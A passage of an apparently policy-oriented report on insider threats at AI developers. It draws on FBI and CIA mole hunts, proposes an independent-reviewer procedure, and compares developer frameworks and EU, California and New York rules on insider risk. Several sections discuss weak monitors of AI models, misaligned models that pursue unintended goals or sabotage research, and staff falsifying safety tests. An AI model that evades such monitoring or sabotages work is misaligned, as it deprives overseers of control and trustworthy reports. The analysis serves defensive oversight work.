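Before Hanssen's arrest, the FBI usually formed a temporary team when it lost an important source. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, one team reviewed old allegations of spying in date order, starting with the 1950s. After two years the team had reached only the 1960s, and the FBI abandoned the project in the summer of 1989, before the team got to the recent losses.

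In 2003 the inspector general recommended a permanent unit at FBI headquarters to determine whether a foreign service had penetrated the bureau. The unit would study operations that had failed or had stopped producing results for no clear reason, so it could start work before anyone had named a suspect. The inspector general also wanted senior executives from the CIA and other agencies to take turns in a senior post in the section that investigates espionage. The FBI had wrongly assumed that the mole it was looking for worked at the CIA, and a CIA officer in that post would have had strong reason to question this.

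Another recommendation dealt with investigators who might themselves be suspects. Some supervisors said they had been unwilling to influence espionage investigations because they feared they were suspects. Because the FBI had no written rules on who should step aside, loyal supervisors held back and a disloyal one could have stayed involved.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General checked on progress in 2007:

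| Recommendation in 2003 | Position in September 2007 |
|---|---|
| A permanent unit that only looks for moles in the FBI | The FBI had a unit but gave it two other programmes to run; it had recently agreed to move them elsewhere |
| A senior espionage post for an outsider | The CIA had verbally agreed to provide a candidate, but nobody had started |
| Written rules on stepping aside | In force since October 2003 |
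| A central store of damaging information about employees | Not yet working; several offices shared information, relying heavily on their managers' personal relationships |

The FBI had resisted the dedicated unit for several years. The DOJ inspector general replied that staff with other duties might handle the allegations they received but would be less likely to notice a pattern that nobody had reported. In a later audit of the FBI's insider threat programme, the inspector general's office made eight more recommendations, and the FBI accepted them all.

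Even a good investigative unit cannot act on reports that do not reach it. In March 2005, Leandro Aragoncillo's workplace told the FBI's Security Division about his involvement in an immigration case. The division referred the report as possible misconduct rather than as a security matter, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. An agent interviewed Aragoncillo on 2 June, and he then spent most of the month on leave in the Philippines. Nobody audited his computer searches until July, and the unit that looks for moles heard about him the day the results came in. The inspector general attributed three months of delay to the misrouting.

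### The cost of a small team

The CIA's Special Task Force, set up in 1986, had the opposite problem. Its inquiry was so closely held that it lacked the people it needed. The managers who chose its four members wanted experienced officers who understood the Directorate of Operations. They did not require anyone trained in investigation or financial reviews, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence.

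The CIA assigned one investigator to the lost cases, but he was also looking for a possible mole in another office. By October 1988 he had reviewed 90 of that office's employees and had ten suspects. He complained that "there are so many problem personalities...that no one stands out".

After a colleague reported Ames's wealth in November 1989, the investigator found that Ames had bought a $540,000 house with no recorded mortgage. In January 1990 the Treasury reported two large cash deposits and a currency exchange, worth about $50,000 in total. When the investigator returned from a training course in March, his superiors sent him abroad to interview a source about another case, and in June they sent him to Europe to assess newly opened East German files. The full check of Ames's finances was delayed until 1992.

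A simple calculation suggests that the CIA kept the team too small. Assume that each person who knows about the hunt has a 2% chance of alerting the mole, through disloyalty or careless talk. A team of four then has about an 8% chance of alerting him, and a team of 12 about 22%. If the hunt takes 12 person-years of work, the small team needs three years and the large team one. The large team saves two years but adds almost 14 percentage points to the risk of a warning, so the small team is better only if a warning would give the mole more than about 14 extra years of freedom.

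The result depends on the invented 2% risk per person, and twelve people rarely work three times as fast as four. A warned mole might also flee, as Edward Lee Howard did. But the CIA could have improved its team by adding one financial specialist instead of tripling it. That would have raised the risk of someone warning the mole from about 8% to just under 10%.

Investigators can also use a specialist without naming the suspect, for example by asking for a review of ten employees' finances when they suspect only one. The drawback is that the specialist also looks through the finances of nine people who are not under suspicion.

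### A procedure for an AI developer

A developer could appoint an independent reviewer, an experienced investigator who answers to the board's audit committee instead of the head of security or the chief executive. This table shows one way to divide the powers:

| Power | Who holds it | Protection against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving reports about security staff | The reviewer | An outside law firm gets a copy, so the reviewer cannot bury a report |
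| Reading the logs | The reviewer, from a separate copy | The reviewer cannot change the logs |
| Keeping the evidence | The law firm | Each file has a digital fingerprint, which no longer matches if anyone alters the file |
| Suspending access | Either of two named directors | The suspension ends after a week unless both renew it |
| Calling the police or government | The reviewer or the law firm | Both directors learn of the call, but nobody needs an executive's permission |

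The reviewer needs a separate copy of the logs because security staff may be able to see who searches the original. The reviewer should also be able to work without changing anything a suspect can see, since Nathan Laatsch expected a change in his permissions to alert him to an inquiry.

The reviewer could be disloyal too. Under these rules he could learn whom the company suspected, but he could not grant access, erase a log or dismiss anyone. He also does not need to see the model weights or training methods. Security staff should be able to report him to the law firm, just as other employees can report them.

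### An invented case

A researcher at a made-up developer gets a message from a recruiter who says he represents an investment fund. He offers to pay off her $41,000 debt, but she owes $14,000. She told the company's insider-risk team about the loan at her last screening, and she suspects that one of its eight members leaked her file.

The researcher contacts the independent reviewer, who informs the law firm and the two directors. The reviewer asks her to keep the messages and not to reply. He does not tell the insider-risk team's manager or the head of security, because either could be the source or could warn a friend.

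**Who holds the evidence**

The reviewer finds that somebody mistyped the researcher's debt as $41,000 in her file. The recruiter repeated the wrong figure, so he almost certainly got it from the file. If the figure had been correct, he could as easily have got it from her bank or a relative.

According to the logs, four accounts opened the file. Two belong to the people who did the screening and one to the manager who approved it. The fourth, which opened the file on three evenings, belongs to an analyst who had no obvious reason to read it. The reviewer gives the law firm copies of the file, the messages and the logs.

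Somebody else may have been using the analyst's account, although the logs now make him look guilty. Door records show that on two of the three evenings he had gone home before someone used the account at a computer in the team's office. The manager was in the building on all three evenings, as were several other people.

Either director could suspend the whole team's access at once, using a control the company set up in advance. That would stop the leak but also warn the culprit. The team can read vetting files but cannot reach the weights or change the logs, so the directors decide to wait a few days. If a suspect could copy the weights, the directors should suspend access immediately, even if that means losing evidence.

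**When to call the police or government.** The law firm calls the FBI on the third day, before anyone questions the team, because the recruiter may be working for a foreign service and the FBI can seek bank and phone records. The FBI may ask the company to leave everyone's access in place while it gathers evidence. In the Laatsch case, the FBI watched him for about four weeks between his first delivery and his arrest. The directors should agree in advance how much more the culprit may take before they end his access.

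In this story the bank records point to the manager, and the directors suspend his access when agents arrive to interview him. The reviewer then tells the analyst that he was under suspicion and has been cleared, and the developer warns everyone else whose file the culprit opened. A real inquiry might never identify anyone. The developer would then have to decide how long to keep watching eight people, most or all of them innocent.

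### What outside evaluators can see

The reviewer investigates people. Outside evaluators, who examine a developer's models and safety practices for another organisation, could also help expose tampering by checking the work of the developer's own evaluators.

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

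Knowing where monitors are weak is useful against disloyal staff as well as misaligned models, because an employee working through an AI agent might get past the same monitors. But a reviewer who finds a weak monitor usually cannot tell whether someone weakened it on purpose. Jurkovic and colleagues also worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. If an Anthropic evaluator had falsified a result before it went into the report, METR could not have detected it.

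Evaluators with more access could repeat some of the tests themselves. If a disloyal employee had falsified five of a developer's 100 test results, outsiders who repeated ten tests chosen at random would have a 42% chance of picking at least one of the five, and those who repeated 50 would have a 97% chance. If the employee had falsified only one result, the chances would drop to 10% and 50%, so the outsiders should always repeat the tests that matter most to a release. They also need to choose the tests themselves and run them on the same version of the model.

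METR now has some of the access it would need for this. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. They are also insiders, so Anthropic has to vet and monitor them like any others.

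More access can lead outsiders to disagree with a company. Anthropic shared extensive private data, as well as the internal report, for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could remove private information from the published review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed it.

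The case for putting evaluators inside companies is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model is used. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the agreements did not give the assessors access comparable to an employee's.

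SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges's objection is most serious if the wrongdoer is an executive who could end METR's access. If a single evaluator is falsifying tests, METR's dependence on the company matters less, because both want to catch him.

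In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Checking for disloyal staff is easier in this respect because outsiders can establish whether a published score matches the raw result without agreeing on how much danger the score indicates.

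### False accusations

Any system for catching disloyal investigators will sometimes accuse loyal ones. This can happen even when the initial suspicion is reasonable, as when the FBI mistook a CIA officer for Hanssen. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General considered the initial choice of suspect understandable, given what the FBI knew. An extensive investigation then found no conclusive evidence against him, but the squad took his ambiguous behaviour as support for its theory.

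Several senior managers doubted that he was the mole, but the FBI left out their doubts and important weaknesses in the evidence when it sent the Justice Department a 70-page report. Prosecutors were still considering the case when the FBI identified Hanssen.

The FBI was the outsider in that investigation, so outsiders can be as stubborn as a suspect's colleagues. An AI developer can reduce the danger by giving all the evidence to someone who did not choose the suspect and asking them to argue for his innocence. In the invented case, such a person would have asked for the door records. The employee Trenchant dismissed in 2025 might also have benefited, because by his account he could not have accessed the tools his colleagues believed he had leaked.

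### Angleton's mole hunt

James Angleton, who ran CIA counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, did more damage with a wider search. In December 1961 a KGB officer, Anatoliy Golitsyn, defected and said the KGB had a mole inside the CIA. Angleton believed him, and his staff investigated dozens of CIA officers. They ruined the careers of several loyal ones but never found a mole among the agency's career officers. Congress later passed a law allowing the CIA to compensate victims of the hunt.

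Golitsyn also cast doubt on later defectors. When another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, defected in 1964, the CIA suspected Moscow had sent him to mislead the agency and held him prisoner for more than three years. It eventually accepted that he was genuine.

One of Angleton's investigators, Clare Edward Petty, came to suspect that Angleton was the mole and secretly built a case against him. The evidence was circumstantial, and Petty's superiors did not accept it. Petty had used the same kind of reasoning against Angleton that had harmed so many others. An investigation therefore needs to be independent of the suspect, and someone with no stake in the theory also needs to judge the evidence.

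For two decades, Angleton strongly influenced whom his staff suspected and how they interpreted the evidence. A developer can avoid giving anyone that much power by closing each inquiry on a set date unless the directors see new evidence. This would sometimes let a real spy escape, since the CIA took more than eight years to catch Ames, but the reviewer could keep the file and reopen it if new evidence appeared. Memories of Angleton may also have made the CIA slower to suspect its own officers in the 1980s, so a reckless hunt can protect later spies as well as harm innocent people.

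### Intrusive monitoring

Monitoring also harms people nobody ever accuses. After Ames's arrest in 1994, the FBI's national security managers proposed random polygraph tests, but its most senior managers refused, largely because loyal employees might fail. The refusal protected some of those employees from suspicion, but it also meant that Hanssen didn't face random tests.

The FBI introduced random polygraph tests after Hanssen's arrest. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, it gave 4,721 security polygraphs in fiscal years 2002 to 2005. If 2% of loyal people had failed, about 94 of them would have fallen under suspicion. If 1 in 2,000 of those tested had been a spy, the tests could have caught at most two or three spies.

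Computer monitoring covers more people, and work messages can reveal an employee's illness, political views or plans to join a union. A developer can limit monitoring to company systems and replace names with numbers, so that an analyst does not see whom an alert concerns. The independent reviewer would reveal the name only if the alert seemed serious. This would also make it harder for a disloyal analyst to look up a particular colleague for a foreign recruiter. In a small team, though, the analyst might still guess who the person is from their work.

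### Leak inquiries and whistleblowers

In the logs, an employee who tells a regulator that the company has hidden a dangerous test result will look much like one stealing for a competitor, because both open sensitive files and send them outside. Executives embarrassed by the disclosure would have a reason to call it a leak, and a security team that reports to them might help find the source.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell whether an employee was dismissed for leaking or for criticising the company's security. In April 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He said that the document he had shared with outside researchers contained nothing sensitive, and that a major reason for his dismissal was a memo he had sent to board members criticising the company's security. OpenAI denied that raising those concerns had led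 to his dismissal.

Before anyone tries to identify the source of a leak, the independent reviewer could ask what information left the company and who received it. If an employee gave evidence of a safety problem to a regulator who may lawfully receive it, the inquiry should end without anyone searching the logs for the employee's name. If the employee also sent the regulator a copy of the weights, the reviewer could investigate only the transfer of the weights.

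A spy might pretend to be a whistleblower, as Hanssen did when he broke into colleagues' computers and said he was exposing a security flaw. Laatsch said he offered secrets to a foreign government because of political disagreement, and he may have been sincere. Without judging either man's motives, a reviewer can see that offering secrets to a foreign government is different from reporting a concern to a regulator, and that a security flaw gave Hanssen no reason to read his colleagues' files.

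## What developers have promised and what the law requires

AI developers have made public promises about security, and the European Union, California and New York all have rules that mention threats from inside the company. Most of these promises and rules are weakest on employees who already have privileged access. No law in the three jurisdictions requires a developer to appoint an independent reviewer or to have two people approve each copy of its model weights.

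### RAND's five security levels

Some developers describe their goals using the five levels in RAND's 2024 report on model weights. Each level should withstand a stronger attacker, whom RAND described partly by how much he could spend on one operation:

| Level | Attacker | Budget, up to | Insider it should withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | None |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 | None |
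| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | $1 million | An employee acting alone, or for criminals or a rival company |
| 4 | Most operations by leading states | $10 million | An employee whom a state has recruited or planted |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | $1 billion | The same, with far more help from outside |

RAND named insiders only at level 3, so a developer at level 2 has promised nothing about its own staff. A developer at level 3 should be able to stop an administrator who wants to sell the weights to a competitor, but perhaps not one advised by a foreign intelligence service. The last column's entries for levels 4 and 5 are inferred from the attackers at those levels, because capable states also recruit employees. Ames and Hanssen had the KGB's help, so stopping someone like them would take level 4 or 5.

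### How Anthropic narrowed its promise

Anthropic has published the most detail about which insiders it tries to stop. Version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, took effect in March 2025. It included a security standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for models with certain dangerous abilities, such as helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. Under the standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal these models' weights, including those by criminal hackers, corporate espionage teams and its own employees. In a footnote, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

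On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed the footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In version 2.2, it promised controls only against "basic insider risk", meaning risk from insiders without access to systems that process model weights. It excluded all insiders working for a state, as well as "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have lasting access to such systems or can request temporary access.

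The safeguards therefore had to stop an employee who could not get into the systems that process the weights and was not working for a state. The effect on different employees was roughly this:

| Employee | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No access to systems that process weights; acting alone or for a rival | Covered | Covered |
| Has such access or can request it; acting alone or for a rival | Probably covered, as part of "most insider risk" | Not covered |
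| Working for a state | Excluded if highly sophisticated | Not covered |

Even under version 2.1, Anthropic did not promise to withstand a state programme that targeted the company by recruiting its staff. The biggest change therefore concerned employees with access to the weights who might steal them for money or for a competitor.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill. A careless new administrator counts as sophisticated if he can request access to the right servers, while an expert hacker in the sales department counts as basic. The two definitions also overlap, since someone who could request access but has not yet done so meets both.

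The standard also called for about 5 to 10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. Some of these employees would need access to the systems that process weights, so Anthropic would have had to hire more of the insiders the standard did not cover.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave its reasons in a changelog that still appears in the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For chemical and biological weapons, it worried about many people using a model without safeguards, which it thought was more likely to happen through jailbreaks (requests worded to get past the safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights. For models that can automate AI research, its main concern was sabotage by the models themselves, which does not require theft.

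The argument about jailbreaks is a reasonable guide to which danger is more likely. But a developer can fix a jailbreak once it learns of it, while nobody can recall stolen weights, and one thief could publish them for everyone. The timing also invites suspicion, because Anthropic relaxed the requirement just as it had to start meeting it. It first applied the standard that same month, when it released Claude Opus 4, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

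### The dispute over cloud companies' staff

A later dispute concerned who counts as an insider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models in their data centres, and some of their staff have physical access to the machines. While version 2.2 was in force, a critic argued in an online discussion that nobody would normally call these people Anthropic's insiders. If they were outsiders, Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage teams would cover a team at one of the three companies, helped by that company's executives. The critic doubted that Anthropic could stop such a team and concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

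An Anthropic employee replied that "insider" could naturally include people at partner companies, but that he had understood "sophisticated" insiders to be those with authorised access to the weights. He did not know why the policy referred to access to systems instead. He read the policy as requiring the safeguards to stop a data centre technician who had no permission to use the weights, and he believed they could. He said he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' security.

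Another participant pointed out that Amazon had designed its servers so that even its most privileged staff could not read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections.

The wording matters because Anthropic's argument for the exclusion relied on there being few such insiders. The critic had expected the definition to cover 50 to 100 people, but estimated 2,000 to 3,000 if it included the cloud companies' staff. If each person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal, the chance of at least one disloyal person would be about 10% among 100 people and 86% among 2,000. These figures overstate the danger, because most people near a server could not copy the weights on their own. A developer that excludes a group because it is small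 should still be able to say how many people are in it.

Anthropic did not settle the question in its February 2026 risk report, which again defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights.

### What protection remains

A company can exclude privileged insiders from a promise and still have defences against them. The February report lists ten notable controls on the weights. Four of them would mainly stop an outsider with a stolen password: hardware login keys, approved devices, hourly logins for privileged accounts, and checks on where a request comes from. An administrator intent on stealing the weights already has a key and an approved laptop. But he would still need a second employee to approve his access, and he would face limits on outgoing data, a block on storing weights outside Anthropic's own systems, and central monitoring.

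Anthropic (2026) also still has non-binding plans from October 2024 on its website. They include an insider threat programme that encourages staff to report risks, tests that imitate a disloyal employee, and regular sweeps for hidden surveillance devices. A sweep might find a recorder like the one at OpenAI even if the person who planted it was allowed in the room.

The exclusion was still in place in the summer of 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account of the next risk report, Anthropic said that its protections did not extend to sophisticated insiders or to states with new methods of attack, and that no frontier developer met that standard. Anthropic also removed caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version without identifying them.

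Under its current policy, Anthropic shares the complete risk reports with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026 it had promised them to all staff with regular clearance, but it decided that some of the information was too sensitive. Sharing the reports widely makes it harder for executives to mislead the public, because many employees can compare them with the public versions. But it also means that at least 200 people learn about weaknesses in the defences. If each of 200 readers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them is.

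### The current policy

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but its strongest statement about insiders is a recommendation for developers whose models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or could help double the pace of AI progress.

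Such a developer should make a strong argument that "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require strong compartments, controls or monitoring for everyone up to the chief executive. The developer has to consider unauthorised changes to models as well as theft. Anthropic recommends roughly RAND's level 4 for protection against outside thieves at this stage.

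On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold because of the progress it expected from future models. Its recommendation on insiders therefore applies to Anthropic too. But Anthropic says in the policy that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", where "them" means all its recommendations for the industry. thezvi read the February version as requiring protection against insiders, but in the current text protection against the most privileged insiders is only a recommendation.

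He also thought it would be surprising if Anthropic did not try hard to do at least what it wanted every developer to do. Anthropic answers that the danger depends on the whole industry, and that if a careful developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This is a better argument against pausing than against controlling staff with privileged access. Controls that stop an administrator from stealing a company's model weights work whatever its rivals do, although they may slow the company's research.

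Anthropic has made three promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a model past the threshold, or soon will, and it has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay development as needed to make a strong case that it has contained the risk. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will match their safety measures and delay development until it does. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay development. So if one serious competitor has a similar model and poor safeguards, none of these promises requires Anthropic to delay development.

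In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027 and to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. It has also built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights, which could reveal that somebody had secretly replaced or altered a model. By 1 July 2027, it wants to complete most items on a list of security improvements. It describes such goals as public targets, not firm commitments.

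The roadmap does not explain who will monitor the people running the central records. The policy has some outside checks, including a roughly annual review of whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. Employees who report that the company has broken the policy can also choose who receives the report, and at least one of the options must be an executive who does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy. But these channels concern breaches of the policy, and a disloyal member of the security team might not have broken any of the policy's promises.

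### Other developers

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models that reach a "high" level of dangerous ability. Its suggested controls include giving staff only the access their work requires and having outside auditors check security regularly. OpenAI has also said it runs an insider-risk programme. But the framework does not specify whether its controls must stop an employee who already has privileged access. OpenAI promised to halt development of models at the higher "critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It had not yet specified them, so nobody could tell which insiders they would cover.

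The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. It recommends about level 2 for models that could give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could fully automate it. RAND's protection against insiders begins at level 3, so a model could give substantial help with a biological weapon without the framework recommending any particular defence against the company's own staff. The company may have such defences anyway, because its ordinary business also depends on keeping secrets.

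In August 2025 xAI set a goal of preventing "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. That goal seems to cover an employee acting alone but not one working for a foreign government.

These policies are hard to compare because some describe attackers and others describe controls. Readers can tell which insiders Anthropic's policy leaves out only because Anthropic defined them. A company with a vaguer promise may have the same gap or a worse one.

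### The European Union's code of practice

Company frameworks like these have served as a foundation for laws in the EU, California and New York, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI policy research group GovAI.

Since 2 August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and for the physical infrastructure they run on. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

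The details are in a voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on insiders.

Under that chapter, a developer has to state which attackers its security should withstand, and the list must include insiders. An appendix sets out measures against them:

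- background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control such access
- training staff to recognise and report insider threats
- isolating models so that they cannot copy themselves out
- checking training data for signs of tampering

The code lets a developer choose other measures that achieve the same purpose. Its background checks cover the right people, since an administrator who controls permissions needs one even if he never opens the weights. But a check at hiring would not catch someone who began spying later. The code also treats AI models as possible insiders, so a developer has to guard against sabotage by its own systems. It does not require a separate team to check the security staff.

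A developer must send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of learning that someone has stolen its model's weights. This deadline does not help if a disloyal administrator has erased the evidence of the theft.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This clause covers theft and tampering by insiders, including those with the most access.

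But the law sets no minimum standard for that protection. A company could describe weak controls and still comply if it followed its framework and did not make misleading claims about it. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so a promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is not automatically a legal duty under the California law.

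Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft or alteration of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an administrator sold a complete model to a foreign government, the company would therefore have no duty to report it under this clause unless the buyer's use of the model killed or injured someone.

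SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage serious risks if they report something that substantially endangers the public. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report these dangers inside the company. An employee could use it to warn about a falsified safety test, but the law does not require the recipient to be independent of the security team.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to companies of about the same size as California's law does. Developers will have to publish a similar framework, but will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter reporting deadline could help investigators preserve evidence,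 but New York, like California, lets each company decide how strong its defences against insiders should be.

### The US government's minimum standards

The US government sets more detailed rules for its own agencies. President Obama ordered those that handle classified information to create insider threat programmes in October 2011, after an Army analyst had leaked hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks. Minimum standards followed in November 2012. Each agency has to:

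- put a senior official in charge of the programme
- bring together relevant records from its security, personnel and counterintelligence offices
- monitor what people do on classified networks
- train its insider threat staff, including in privacy law
- teach employees with clearances to recognise and report threats, within 30 days of starting and every year after that

Since 2016, private contractors with clearances have had to run similar programmes. An AI developer that does classified work may need one, but the rules protect the government's secrets, not the weights of the developer's commercial models.

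The standards tell an organisation what to set up, while the AI rules leave it to describe its own approach. The monitoring covers everyone on a classified network, including administrators. A central programme could also have combined what Ames's colleagues in Rome had noticed about him.

An agency must let an interagency task force assess its programme, and must limit who can see the records. But the standards do not require anyone outside the programme to monitor its staff individually. In Nathan Laatsch's case, the warning came from a foreign government.

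### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Privileged insiders | Tampering as well as theft | Independent checks on security staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's levels (2024) | From level 3 | Mainly theft of weights | Outside tests of the defences, but no separate check on staff |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections | Excluded | Mainly theft of weights | No specific requirement |
| Anthropic's recommendation for the most advanced models | Yes, up to the chief executive, but not binding | Yes | Not specified |
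| OpenAI (April 2025) | Not specified | Not specified for insiders | Outside security audits, but no separate check on staff |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Only where it recommends level 3 or 4 | Mainly theft of weights | Not specified |
| xAI (August 2025) | Unclear | Theft | Not specified |
| EU code of practice | Yes, including people who control access | Yes | No specific requirement |
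| California SB 53 | Yes, but the company chooses the controls | Yes, for unreleased weights | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | No |
| US minimum standards | Yes, on classified networks | Yes, including damage to an agency's capabilities | Outside assessment of the programme, not of each member |
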